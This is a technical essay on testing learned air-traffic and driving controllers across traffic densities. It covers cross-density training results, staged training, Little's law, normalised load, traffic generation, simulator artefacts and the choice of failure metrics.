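In the second experiment, Groot and colleagues trained three policies, at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile. They then ran each policy at all six test densities.

In heavier traffic, the policy trained at a density of 25 had far more losses of separation than the other two. It flew at a higher horizontal speed than the others at every test density, and in dense traffic it loitered, as described in the previous section. Groot and colleagues suggest that the policies trained in denser traffic may be more "cautious".

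A density of 2,000, which puts about 16,500 drones in the disc, is not meant to be realistic. A drone that enters a layer at random has a 25% chance of immediately being too close to another, and over eight layers the chance of this happening at least once is about 90%. The policy trained at this density nevertheless had the best record at most of the test densities. Up to 150, it did about as well as the policy trained at 300. It had fewer losses of separation at 200 and even at 300, the other policy's training density.

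This also helps explain the puzzling row at 200 in the table, where the policy trained at 2,000 beat both the geometric rule and the policy trained at 200. All the learned policies shared the same inputs, actions and reward, so a better policy for that traffic existed and training at 200 had not produced it.

At densities of 25 and 50, the policy trained at 2,000 no longer had fewer losses of separation than the geometric rule, and as the previous section noted, its losses became more severe. It still had fewer losses than the policies trained at those densities, because it roughly matched the rule, and the rule had about half their losses. Counting only losses, then, unfamiliarity with the density did no harm in light traffic either. But an operator whose traffic is usually light has no reason to use a learned policy, because the rule would do as well and is much easier to inspect.

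Policies trained in denser traffic also caused fewer conflicts, although the reward has no term for conflicts. Groot and colleagues suggest that in crowded layers one conflict easily leads to another, so a policy has to avoid conflicts in order to avoid losses of separation. That seems plausible, and it would explain why avoiding conflicts also helps in moderate traffic.

When Groot and colleagues compared the methods by total reward, the learned policies did better against the rule than they do in the table, which counts each loss of separation once, however long it lasts. The reward includes a penalty for every time step spent too close, so a policy that accepts two brief losses to avoid a long one can earn a higher reward despite having more losses.

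### Should training traffic be harder than expected?

Groot and colleagues advise training on traffic of "(much) higher complexity" than the controller will meet in service. They argue that dense traffic produces more of the rare events a policy learns from, and more varied ones, such as conflicts with several drones at once.

They support the second reason by comparing the policies trained at 300 and 2,000. The two performed equally well up to 150 but not above it, where conflicts with several drones are more common. They argue that the policies would have stayed equal if they were equally good at every kind of conflict. This suggests that the policy trained at 2,000 was better at complicated conflicts, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause, because denser traffic also supplies more examples of every kind of conflict. One could separate the effect of variety from that of the number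 of examples by training a policy at 300 for much longer, or by replaying its failures more often, until it had learned from as many losses of separation as the policy trained at 2,000.

The evidence for the advice is good at test densities between 100 and 300, where the training traffic was 7 to 20 times as dense as the test traffic. At 25 and 50, where it was 40 to 80 times as dense, the benefit over the rule disappeared and severity went up. The cross-test included only three training densities, so it is unclear whether a policy trained at, say, 600 would have kept the benefit at both low and high test densities. Groot and colleagues also didn't cross-test a policy trained on a mixture of densities, which is the obvious alternative and the one Aziz and Wei chose in 2026.

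One acknowledged limit is that traffic was spread evenly, whereas real drones would gather in hotspots. A drone might then pass from nearly empty air into heavy traffic and out again within a minute, and a weakness in light traffic would matter on almost every flight, not just on quiet days.

The result is also limited because this was mostly a single-agent problem. Only about one drone in twenty was changing altitude at any moment, and the rest behaved like moving obstacles. Where every aircraft follows the learned policy, a new density also changes how the neighbours behave, since they are reacting to unfamiliar traffic too. Every aircraft does follow the learned policy in Guo and colleagues' experiment, and its failures on layout C are consistent with this concern, but it lacks the matched training needed to show whether this effect caused them.

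One reason training at 2,000 worked at all is that the drone can't reverse its climb or descent, so even one that acts at random eventually reaches its new layer. Groot and colleagues designed the task this way to make learning more stable. The policy only has to learn to stay clear of other aircraft on the way. In a task where the aircraft can fail to reach its destination, training in extreme traffic from the start might teach it very little.

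### Raising the density in stages

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets its controller a task in which an aircraft can get lost. The controlled aircraft has to cross a square of airspace, 400 kilometres on a side with three flight levels, and find a waypoint. The other aircraft fly straight along fixed routes and, as in Delft, never react. At each step the controlled aircraft can turn 5 degrees left or right, speed up or slow down by 50 knots, and move up or down one level. It can also leave its heading, speed or level unchanged, which gives 27 possible combinations.

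The policy is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. It starts with 27 random scores, one for each combination, and refines them in ten passes, guided by what it observes. It then carries out the combination with the highest score. Several quite different manoeuvres can score well at once, which is an advantage over the many policies that spread their choices around a single preferred manoeuvre and have few alternatives if something blocks it.

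Training ran through 12 stages. The first had one route, three other aircraft and a separation minimum of 4.5 kilometres. Each new stage added a route and three aircraft and widened the minimum by half a kilometre, so the last had 12 routes, 36 aircraft and a 10-kilometre minimum. The policy moved up a stage after succeeding in 90 of the latest 100 episodes. This let it learn to find the waypoint in nearly empty airspace before it had to handle heavier traffic.

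The tests used 24, 36 and 48 other aircraft, with 1,000 episodes at each level. The last training stage had 36, so 24 is within the range of the training stages and 48 is a third more than the policy had met in any of them. Li, Liu and colleagues tested several learned policies, and the table shows the one that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm described in the first section. All figures are percentages of episodes, and a timeout means the aircraft failed to reach its waypoint within 1,000 steps.

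| Other aircraft | Loss of separation, diffusion | Near mid-air collision, diffusion | Timeout, diffusion | Loss of separation, PPO | Near mid-air collision, PPO | Timeout, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 48 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 |

With 24 other aircraft, the two policies perform similarly. Both reached the waypoint every time, as did two of the other three policies. Testing only at that level would not have revealed the large differences that appear at 36. PPO's losses of separation rose elevenfold between 24 and 36 aircraft, then by only a third between 36 and 48. The sharpest deterioration therefore came before traffic exceeded the last training stage, so a tester who looks only beyond the training range could miss it.

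The diffusion policy's failures changed in both type and number. At 48 aircraft, the two policies reached their waypoints in 94.1% and 93.3% of episodes, but when the diffusion policy failed it usually ran out of time, while PPO nearly always failed by a near mid-air collision. In a simulation with a time limit, a timeout is a much better failure than a near collision. But a real aircraft that can't get out of a crowded sector keeps burning fuel and taking up space, so timeouts shouldn't automatically count as safe outcomes.

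To test how much of this is due to the stages, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a version of the diffusion policy without them, in the hardest traffic from the start. With 48 other aircraft, this version had near mid-air collisions in 2.9% of episodes, compared with 1.2% for the staged version. Losses of separation rose from 2.8% to 6.4% and timeouts from 4.7% to 9.5%. Starting in the hardest traffic was worse on all three measures, which fits the suspicion that the Delft result depended on a task in which the drone always arrives.

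The diffusion model seems to have mattered even more than the staged training. When Li, Liu and colleagues kept the staged training but replaced the diffusion model with a conventional policy centred on a single action, the rate of near mid-air collisions rose to 6.4%. A developer who adds staged training to a conventional controller shouldn't expect to match the figures in the table.

The comparison with and without stages covers only the heaviest traffic. Light traffic, where the Delft policy trained at 2,000 had trouble, is a more interesting place to look for side effects of staged training, because a policy that finishes in dense traffic may lose what it learned earlier. The training memory holds a million steps. A successful episode with 36 other aircraft took about 280 steps on average, so the memory covers roughly the last 3,600 of the 10,000 training episodes. Unless the policy reached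 the late stages very late, it spent the final part of its training on dense traffic alone. It still did well with 24 other aircraft, but that is two-thirds of the final training density, whereas the Delft reversal appeared at one-fortieth of the training density. Testing the finished policy with 3, 6 and 12 other aircraft would take little extra work, since the scenarios already exist from the early stages.

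Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. It gives a step as about 30 seconds, so a successful episode of 280 steps would last well over two hours, in airspace that an airliner crosses in half an hour. The collision figures are also odd. An aircraft that strays within 10 kilometres of another on a random line has only about a 2% chance of coming within 0.2 kilometres, the paper's threshold for a near mid-air collision, yet PPO in the heaviest traffic had 60% as many episodes with a near mid-air collision as with a loss of separation. The simulator may have used different distances or times from those in the paper. The comparisons between methods should still hold, since all of them ran in the same simulator, but the percentages are not a good guide to what would happen in a real sector.

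### Driving and other sectors

One way to handle changing traffic is to limit what a driving policy can do, so that less depends on the conditions it met in training. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) applies this approach to simulated motorway driving. The policy chooses from ready-made manoeuvres, called options, such as a lane change, whereas most learned driving policies set the steering and acceleration at every time step. Each option has built-in safety and comfort limits and runs until it is finished, which may take many time steps. The designer can base options on existing driver assistance, such as cruise control.

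In the hybrid options version, the policy chooses its actions along the road and across it separately, so it can adjust its speed while changing lanes. De Cooman and Suykens report that this version performed better under varying traffic conditions than the others they tried, and that it also outperformed policies that set the controls directly.

The result concerns the ranking of methods. The best method under varying traffic may still perform much worse in one kind of traffic than in another, and that difference matters most for a stress test. Unlike trained behaviour, a built-in limit such as a minimum gap before a lane change stays the same whether the road is empty or full. But the policy still has to decide when to change lanes, and that decision can go wrong in unfamiliar traffic. In dense traffic, a cautious limit might also leave the car stuck behind a lorry for miles, or waiting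 in a lane that is about to end. A test of such a controller should therefore record collisions, missed exits and long delays at each density.

Cross-tests also make sense for traffic signals and power grids, where the load is the number of vehicles arriving per hour or the electricity that customers draw. The Delft results are unlikely to carry over unchanged. If training in light traffic works poorly because failures are rare, the benefit of training at higher loads depends largely on how often the reward carries information. A signal controller penalized for every second a vehicle waits gets useful feedback even at night, so training it at rush-hour levels would help less. It might even make the controller worse, if it learned long green phases that suit long queues and then kept a lone car waiting at an empty junction. A grid controller penalized only for overloaded lines is closer to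 the drones, because on a mild day no lines overload and it learns almost nothing. Training that controller at higher loads than expected seems worth trying, with a separate test at low load to measure any loss in performance there.

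## Choosing the loads and building the traffic

The tester sets the demand, but the density also depends on how long the controller keeps each aircraft in the sector. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, links the two:

average number present = arrival rate × average time in the system

By Little's law, the average number of vehicles present equals the entry rate times the average crossing time. This holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as vehicles leave at the same average rate as they enter. If 12 aircraft an hour enter a sector that takes 40 minutes to cross, 8 are present on average. A controller that cuts speed by 30% lengthens the crossing to 57 minutes and raises the average to 11.4, an increase of 43% at the same entry rate. In the gas model, each aircraft still has the same number of conflicts per hour, because the lower relative speed offsets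 the higher density. But each aircraft spends 43% longer in the sector, so its conflicts per flight rise by the same proportion.

### Grouping results by demand

Suppose a second controller keeps its aircraft at full speed. If the tester groups runs by density, the slow controller's runs at 12 aircraft an hour are compared with the fast controller's runs at 17 an hour, since both have about 11.4 aircraft present. If their failure rates were equal, the two would look equally good, although the slow one handled 30% fewer aircraft an hour. Grouping by demand compares the controllers under the same arrival rate, so any crowding that one of them causes counts against it.

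The resulting density should still appear beside each result. Dividing it by the density of undelayed traffic (8 in the example) shows how much longer flights took. If the density climbs throughout a run without settling, vehicles are entering faster than the controller lets them out. The result for that demand should say this instead of giving an average density, which would depend on when the run stopped.

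Aziz and Wei grouped their episodes by the largest number of aircraft present at once, and the share of episodes in each group can be calculated from their printed averages. In the airspace used for training, about 10% of the earlier design's episodes were in the heaviest group, compared with 7 or 8% of the new network's, although the traffic came from the same random draw. The earlier design kept aircraft near their preferred speed 58% of the time and the new network 74%, so the earlier one probably slowed more aircraft and pushed some episodes into a heavier group. Chance could explain part of such a small gap, but the two designs' heavy-traffic results still come from slightly different traffic.

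The number of aircraft in a scenario is a poor measure of load too. Aziz and Wei used up to 20 aircraft per episode, entering 60 to 1,200 seconds apart. Their sector is 60 nautical miles across and takes 40 minutes to cross at 90 knots. If 20 aircraft enter a minute apart, they will all be in the sector at once, but if they enter 20 minutes apart, there will never be more than two or three.

Setting the density is reasonable when the policy controls only a few of the vehicles. Groot and colleagues in effect used Little's law to calculate how often to create drones for a chosen density. A straight path across a disc of radius R has an average length of πR/2, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second takes about 471 seconds on average to cross their disc, which has a radius of 3 kilometres. To keep 2,473 drones present, the simulator has to create one every 0.19 seconds. The policy controlled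 only about one drone in twenty, so even if all of those had flown at half speed, the density would have risen by only about 5%. When every aircraft follows the policy, the same calculation gives the correct density only if there are no delays.

Some simulations hold the density constant by adding a vehicle each time another leaves. A controller that slows traffic therefore reduces the demand it faces, so the tester needs to report how many vehicles got through per hour.

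### Density relative to the separation minimum

Thirty aircraft in a sector may be a lot or very few, depending on how far apart they have to stay. A simple way to compare loads is to count the aircraft that would be inside one circle with the radius of the separation minimum, S, if traffic were spread evenly:

normalised load = density × π × S²

For N aircraft at one height in a round sector of radius R, with minimum separation S, this is N × (S/R)². Eleven aircraft in Aziz and Wei's sector, with a radius of 30 miles and a 5-mile minimum, give 11/36, or about 0.31. The Delft figure is only about 0.04 per layer, despite a density of 300 drones per square nautical mile, because the drones were spread over 16 layers and had to stay only 50 metres apart.

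| Traffic | Separation minimum | Normalised load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delft, 25 drones per square nautical mile | 50 m | 0.004 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues, 36 aircraft on three levels | 10 km | 0.02 |
| Delft, 300 drones per square nautical mile | 50 m | 0.04 |
| Delft, 2,000 drones per square nautical mile | 50 m | 0.29 |
| Aziz and Wei, 11 aircraft | 5 nautical miles | 0.31 |
| Aziz and Wei, 20 aircraft | 5 nautical miles | 0.56 |

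By this measure, the Delft training density of 2,000, which was not meant to be realistic, is about as crowded as 11 aircraft in Aziz and Wei's sector. Readers therefore can't interpret "high density" in a paper's abstract unless the abstract also states the separation minimum. Changing the minimum also changes the load. With the 3-mile minimum that Brittain and Wei used, the same 11 aircraft would give a load of only 0.11.

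The measure assumes that aircraft are spread evenly, so it understates crowding on routes. If those 11 aircraft are spread along two 60-mile routes, the 10 miles of route within the 5-mile minimum of any point hold about 0.9 aircraft on average, three times the figure in the table. The measure also leaves out speed, so doubling every aircraft's speed doubles the conflicts per hour but doesn't change the normalised load. It is useful for spotting when two tests have very different loads, but it can't show that they are equally hard.

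### How far to go, and in what steps

A sweep should start with a single vehicle. A policy that wanders or fails to arrive in an otherwise empty sector has a fault unrelated to load, and without this test that fault would be mixed into the results at every other load. An empty sector is also an unusual input, even for a network like Aziz and Wei's that accepts any number of intruders.

From there the levels should cover the lightest traffic expected in service, the training density and the expected peak, and then continue upwards. For an imaginary round sector with a radius of 30 miles, a 5-mile minimum and a crossing time of 40 minutes, and a policy trained with about 10 aircraft present, the levels might be:

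| Level | Demand per hour | Present without delays | Normalised load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single vehicle | one only | 1 | none |
| Lightest expected traffic | 3 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Training density | 15 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Expected peak | 24 | 16 | 0.44 |
| Beyond the peak | 36 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Further beyond | 54 | 36 | 1.00 |

The sweep can stop once the controller fails, or once every comparison method does. If the controller fails at 36 an hour but a geometric rule handles the same traffic, the load was manageable and the controller is at fault. If all of them fail, heavier traffic will reveal little more about the controller. A controller that has not failed by the expected peak still needs testing beyond it, because the tester can't otherwise tell whether the peak is close to the load at which it fails.

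The load can roughly double from one level to the next at first, with smaller steps added where the failure rate jumps. The jump may lie well inside the training range, as it did for one of Li, Liu and colleagues' policies.

Heavy traffic can take longer to simulate. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) describes a set of linked tools for testing driving software. The tools ran at 0.38 times real time with one other vehicle and at about 0.20 with 16. A comparison method can add even more computing time. *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 cars at a lane closure on roads with different grip. Its most elaborate hand-designed planner needed 30 seconds per scenario on 48 processor workers, compared with 0.42 seconds on one graphics card for a learned policy. The study ran the learned policies on 1,024 scenarios and the planner on the first 32 of them, which is sensible when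 the comparison method is slow.

### Training densities against test densities

The Delft cross-test used three training densities and six test densities. To repeat this approach, a developer can make a table with one row per training density. In the example below, each cell gives the test density as a multiple of the training density, and the failure rate would go beside it.

| Aircraft present in training | Test with 2 | Test with 5 | Test with 10 | Test with 20 | Test with 30 |
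| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 (matched) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 (matched) | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 (matched) | 1.5 |
| 5 to 20, mixed | below range | in range | in range | in range | above range |

As in the Delft test, only comparisons within a column, where every policy faces the same traffic density, separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the traffic. If the policy trained at that density is not the best in its column, as happened at Delft, the developer should train at the density that produced the best policy.

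Each row needs several training runs. Zhu and colleagues trained each type of policy four times with different random seeds. On a slippery road, the drop in the share of cars that got past the closure differed by 41 to 76 percentage points between policies of the same type, which was more than the differences between the averages for the three types. With one policy per row, luck in training could produce almost any pattern. Four rows with three seeds each require 12 training runs, and testing each resulting policy at five densities requires 60 evaluations.

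That extra work is worthwhile when the developer still has to choose a training density, or when a sweep has found failures in traffic that a comparison method handles. It is hard to justify if the controller will go into service unchanged or if traffic in service hardly varies. In those cases, it is enough to sweep the finished policy alongside a geometric rule for comparison.

### Traffic in which only the load changes

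Tests that vary the load can easily change other conditions too. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared driving policies at road junctions of increasing "complexity". From the second junction to the third, the number of traffic streams rose from three to five, but total demand rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 vehicles a second, if the stated rates apply to each stream. The number of vehicles that turned suddenly near the car also rose, from one to two. The weakest policy's success rate fell from 91% to 77%. Since demand hardly changed, the extra streams and sudden turns are more likely causes of the drop than the load.

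The method for choosing entry positions can change the load without anyone noticing. Groot and colleagues pick a random heading for each drone, then a random point on a line across the disc at right angles to that heading, and trace the path back to the edge to find the drone's entry point. Picking a random point on the edge instead would send too many drones along short paths near the rim. About 29% of paths would lie in the two strips at the sides of the disc, each a twentieth of its width, compared with 10% under an even spread. The average path would also be 19% shorter, so by Little's law the disc would hold 19% fewer drones at the same entry rate.

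The rim also distorts results because drones there have neighbours on only one side, and new drones can appear with little warning. At Delft, the simulator recorded results only within 2.5 kilometres of the centre, which left a 500-metre margin for drones to fly through first. This margin made up 31% of the simulated area.

A sector that starts empty also needs time to fill. At 10 metres a second, the longest path across the Delft disc takes 600 seconds, so measurements should not start before then. If the controller delays traffic, the sector takes longer to fill, and the tester should wait until the number of aircraft in it stops rising. A scenario with a fixed list of aircraft, like Aziz and Wei's, fills and then empties again, so its peak may last only a few minutes.

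The tester also needs to check the gaps between aircraft entering a route. At 110 knots, an aircraft that enters 60 seconds behind another is only 1.8 miles behind it, much less than a 5-mile separation minimum. The traffic generator can delay the second aircraft or send it onto another route, but delaying it lowers the demand. The same problem occurs in a road simulator when the tester requests more cars than a lane has room for. The tester should therefore log how many vehicles actually entered and use that number in the results.

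Every method should also face the same random scenarios, because otherwise one may get easier traffic. Zhu and colleagues create matched copies of each scenario, with the same starting positions, routes and controllers, and change only the road surface. Before comparing two runs, their software checks that the recorded settings differ only in what the tester meant to change. A load sweep can use most of this approach. The tester generates the heaviest traffic once, gives each vehicle a random number between 0 and 1, and halves the demand by keeping only the vehicles with numbers below 0.5. The heavier traffic then differs from the lighter traffic only in its extra vehicles.

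If the simulator creates traffic during the run, as at Delft, the traffic needs its own sequence of random numbers. If the policy draws from the same sequence, a method that uses one extra number will change every vehicle created afterwards.

Runs with identical settings can still differ. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the batch size, the number of scenarios run side by side on the graphics card, between 70 and 112 of 768 vehicle outcomes changed, while plain reruns changed at most two. The average success rate stayed about the same. Anyone comparing individual runs should therefore keep the batch size fixed, though it matters less for comparing averages.

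### Hotspots and surges

Two sectors with the same average density can be very different to control. Suppose half the aircraft are in a tenth of the area. The density there is five times the average, and since conflicts grow with the square of the density, the whole sector has about 2.8 times as many conflicts as it would if the aircraft were spread evenly. A tester can create such hotspots by moving the entry points or destinations closer together while keeping demand fixed, and can then report the highest local density along with the average.

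Traffic also changes during a run. Rong and colleagues sent a car through six junctions in a row, with traffic that built up and then eased off. Their controller completed 94% of runs without a collision, and three other learned policies completed 80% to 92%.

It is hard to learn much about surges from these figures. If all six junctions had been as hard as the hardest single junction in the same paper, and failures were independent, the best controller would have completed about 84% of runs and the weakest about 21%. The controllers did far better, so most of the six junctions were probably easier, or the policies improved as they went. The figures come from training rounds, while the policies were still learning. They also cover whole runs, so they don't show whether collisions happened before, during or after the peak.

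A surge test should use a policy that no longer learns, and count failures separately as traffic builds up, at the peak and afterwards. The backlog can take a long time to clear. For example, suppose a merge that can carry 92 aircraft an hour receives 120 an hour for ten minutes, then 60. Nearly five aircraft are still waiting when the surge ends, and clearing them takes about nine more minutes. Comparing the surge with a steady run at the peak density shows whether the change in traffic causes failures that the density alone does not.

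### Random, recorded and constrained traffic

Random traffic lets the tester estimate how often failures happen, provided the draw resembles traffic in service. However, most runs are uneventful. Recorded traffic contains combinations that a generator's designer would not think of, but it covers only the loads that occurred, and the recorded vehicles don't react to the new controller. It is also slow to collect. Ito and Azumi cite a project that watched junctions with cameras, laser scanners and weather radar and found 24 edge cases in about six months.

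They compared random with constrained traffic in simulation. A car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, approached a junction where buildings hid the crossing traffic. In the random version, another vehicle started anywhere on the crossing approach after a random delay. In the constrained version, that vehicle started close to the junction and set off as the test car approached. A run counted as an edge case if the two vehicles crossed the same point less than 2 seconds apart, or came within 3 seconds of a predicted collision.

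Random placement produced 10 edge cases in 25 runs, and constrained placement produced 20. The time to find each one fell from 260 seconds to 110. But the other vehicle's average speed also rose from 7.5 to 11.5 metres a second, and its start was timed to the test car's arrival, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from placement.

The 80% yield also applies only to approaches on which a fast vehicle arrives at nearly the same moment as the test car, so the tester would need to know how common those are before estimating the junction's failure rate in service. All 20 constrained edge cases were close crossings, while the 10 random ones included other kinds. Constraining the traffic found more of one hazard but would probably have missed others. For a load sweep, random traffic should supply the failure rates, and a separate batch of constrained scenarios should cover situations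 that are rare at light loads, such as two intruders at once.

### Failures that the simulator hides

A simulator that removes aircraft after a near mid-air collision makes the remaining traffic easier, which helps worse controllers more. If it removes 40% of aircraft, on average halfway through their flights, the density falls by 20% and the number of conflicts by 36%. Aziz and Wei remove aircraft this way, but the effect is small. Even their earlier design averaged only 0.34 near mid-air collisions per episode in the heaviest traffic, so the simulator removed less than one aircraft per episode on average.

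Their simulator also removes any aircraft that is 20 minutes overdue, because its battery would run out. Without such a rule, hovering aircraft that wait for each other could block the sector forever. But the rule limits how crowded the sector can get. If an undelayed flight takes 40 minutes, no aircraft stays longer than 60, so the density can't exceed the undelayed level by more than half, even if no aircraft gets through. A complete standstill could then look like heavy but stable traffic.

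The tester can detect both problems by counting removals by cause and comparing the number of aircraft present with the number Little's law gives for undelayed traffic. A shortfall suggests that aircraft are being removed. After a near mid-air collision, it is best to leave both aircraft flying and count the event once, since they have not actually collided. On a road, a crashed car should stay where it is and block its lane. Overdue aircraft should count as failures.

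A run that ends early leaves less time for further failures. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a car that has already failed has fewer chances to collide, so a bad controller can have a low collision count. On the most slippery roads, the time each car drove without failing fell from about 53 seconds to between 16 and 25. Zhu and colleagues therefore count all 12 cars and, when a run is cut short, count any car that has not passed the closure as a failure to pass.

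Their simulator restarts the whole scenario if one car overturns, and it counts every car that has not yet passed as a failure. When one lane became slippery, the share of cars in the other lane that got past the closure fell from 82–88% to 28–62%. Collisions there rose only from about 1% to 3–6%, and most of the loss came from restarts. The same problem can affect tests at different loads, because the more vehicles there are, the more likely it is that one of them will end the run for all. The tester should report how long runs lasted at each load and how many ended early, and should let the other vehicles continue wherever the simulator allows it.

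Some scenarios have no safe solution. Aziz and Wei found that some of their randomly drawn routes would have required every aircraft to hover. They let the simulator end an aircraft's flight if the aircraft was in a loss of separation and could slow to a stop. This keeps the experiment running but cuts short the losses of separation that the test is supposed to measure, so the results need a separate column for flights that end this way.

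Ito and Azumi had a related problem in another experiment at a blind junction, where the other vehicles never gave way. Several collisions happened when the test car slowed for a distant vehicle and a nearer one drove into its path. It is debatable whether such collisions should count against any controller.

A simple physical check can flag levels that may be impossible in advance. Zhu and colleagues had a car brake fully from 16 metres a second at the start of a slippery patch 140 metres long. At the two lowest grip levels, the car could not stop within the patch, so they marked those levels as extreme. This did not prove the levels impossible, because a controller could slow down or change lanes earlier, and one hand-designed planner got just over half of its cars past the closure at those levels.

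A stronger check is to give the scenario to a planner that knows all future arrivals. If the planner finds a safe solution, the scenario is fair. If it doesn't, and it hasn't tried every possibility, the scenario may still be solvable. The tester should decide which scenarios to exclude before running the learned controller, and report how many were excluded at each load. Removing scenarios afterwards because the controller failed them would make any controller look safe.

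## Choosing what to measure

After settling the loads and the traffic, the tester has to decide which numbers to record. That choice can change which controller ranks best, as Aziz and Wei's results show. They compared the earlier attention-only design with transformers of one, two and three layers. They trained each network three times from different random seeds and ran every trained copy for 1,000 episodes on each of four route layouts. One was the training layout, in which two routes cross. The other three were new to the networks: three routes that merge, the same merge followed by a four-way crossing, and random routes that each pass through a random point.

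These are the averages over all four layouts:

| Network | Near mid-air collisions per episode | Time in loss of separation, summed over pairs | Time within 10 knots of desired speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 0.027 | 1,115 s | 57% |
| One layer | 0.002 | 678 s | 70% |
| Two layers | 0.001 | 1,153 s | 65% |
| Three layers | 0.037 | 966 s | 72% |

A tester would choose the two-layer network based on near mid-air collisions, the one-layer network based on time in loss of separation, and the three-layer network based on speed. Aziz and Wei prefer the one-layer network for its combined safety record. They suspect that the deeper networks had too few training updates or put too much weight on the speed reward, which an aircraft earns in every second without a conflict. The three-layer network's results fit the second explanation, since it kept closest to the desired speeds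 and had the most near mid-air collisions.

Results also depend on whether a study counts near mid-air collisions or the aircraft involved in them. When rare, independent events each add one to a count, the variance between runs is about equal to the mean. In these results the variance is about twice the mean (0.009 against 0.005 for the one-layer network on the training layout), probably because they count aircraft, so each near mid-air collision adds two. If so, the one-layer network had about 13 near mid-air collisions in 12,000 episodes and the two-layer network had 3. This doesn't change the ratios between the networks, but a comparison with a study that counts each near mid-air collision once would be off by a factor of two.

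### Averages and the traffic mix

The attention-only network averaged 0.081 near mid-air collisions per episode on the training layout. This average combines the three rates in the first section's table: 0.008 with up to 5 aircraft, 0.080 with 6 to 10, and 0.337 with 11 or more. Episodes with 11 or more aircraft were about a tenth of the total but produced about 40% of the near mid-air collisions.

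An operator whose traffic has a different mix needs a different average:

expected rate = sum over load levels of (share of traffic at that level × failure rate at that level)

A quiet sector with 80% of its traffic in the lightest group, 15% in the middle and 5% in the heaviest would have 0.80 × 0.008 + 0.15 × 0.080 + 0.05 × 0.337 = 0.035 near mid-air collisions per episode. A busy sector with a 20/30/50 mix would have 0.194, more than five times as many with the same controller. The published average doesn't match the rate in either sector.

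This only works if the levels are narrow enough. The group of "11 or more" covers everything from 11 to 20 aircraft, so a sector that often has 18 would probably do worse than 0.337. It also works better with levels of demand, which the controller can't influence.

Averaging over layouts causes a similar problem because it hides differences between them. The three-layer network had about half as many near mid-air collisions as the attention-only one on the training layout (0.040 against 0.081), but about four times as many on the three new layouts (0.036 against 0.009).

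Averaging over trained copies can hide a bad one. In the heaviest traffic on the layout with a merge and a crossing, the three-layer network averaged 0.177 near mid-air collisions per episode across three copies. All three could be mediocre, or two could be good and one bad. An operator will install only one copy, so the results for each copy should appear separately.

### Per episode, per aircraft or per pair

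From the lightest group to the heaviest, the attention-only network's rate of near mid-air collisions rises about 42-fold. That is the increase per episode. To see how it changes with the denominator, assume that the lightest group typically has 3 aircraft and the heaviest 14:

| Near mid-air collisions | 3 aircraft | 14 aircraft | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per episode | 0.008 | 0.337 | 42-fold |
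| Per aircraft | 0.0027 | 0.024 | 9-fold |
| Per pair of aircraft | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 1.4-fold |

All three increases are correct, but they suit different purposes. People who live under the airspace want to know how often anything goes wrong above them, so they need the rate per episode or, better, per hour of operation. A passenger is on one aircraft and needs the rate per flight. A developer who wants to know whether the controller handles each encounter less well needs the rate per pair. Most of the deterioration disappears by that measure, because 14 aircraft form 91 pairs and 3 aircraft form only 3.

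The per-pair figure is uncertain, though, because it depends on assumed group sizes. With 4 and 13 aircraft instead of 3 and 14, the increase per pair would be 3.2-fold. The rate for the lightest group also seems to be based on only about four near mid-air collisions. Testers can avoid assuming group sizes by logging how many aircraft are present at each moment.

When a rate is averaged across traffic levels, the weights also have to match its denominator. Suppose a sector has 3 aircraft present for 80% of the time, 8 for 15% and 14 for 5%. The densest traffic occupies only 5% of the hours but accounts for 16% of the flight time. A rate per hour of operation should therefore weight each traffic level by its share of hours, and a rate per flight hour should weight it by its share of flight time.

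Rates per flight hour can make slow or roundabout flying look safer than it is. In the drone study by Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, the table-only method at the highest take-off rate had only 8% more near mid-air collisions per flight hour than no avoidance, but more than eight times as many per flight, because its winding routes made flights longer.

Dividing losses of separation by the number of conflicts is even worse, because the controller can create conflicts. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that changed the heading and speed of every drone in an area. During training it learned to resolve 99.7% of conflicts, but it had more losses of separation than a geometric rule because it also had more conflicts. For example, a controller that resolves 99.7% of 2,000 conflicts has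 6 losses, while one that resolves 99.5% of 1,000 has 5.

### How close, and for how long

Aziz and Wei's one-layer network had no near mid-air collisions on the training layout in either the lightest or the heaviest traffic, so that measure alone shows no difference between them. Zero in a couple of hundred episodes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. But the network's time in loss of separation rose from 119 seconds per episode in the lightest traffic to 4,060 in the heaviest.

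The 4,060 seconds are a sum over pairs, so one pair could have been too close for more than an hour, or all 91 pairs among 14 aircraft for 45 seconds each. With the same assumed numbers of aircraft, the time per pair rose only from 40 seconds to 45, but the time each aircraft spent with another inside the minimum rose from about 80 seconds to nearly ten minutes. The network seems to have handled each pair about as well as before, but passengers were much worse off.

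A tester should therefore record how many losses of separation occur and how long each one lasts, not just their total time. The length of each loss also matters because one that lasts for minutes leaves more time for a gust of wind or a navigation error to make it worse.

Neither number includes how close the aircraft came. Both Ribeiro and colleagues and Groot and colleagues use the same measure of severity:

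severity = 1 − (closest distance ÷ separation minimum)

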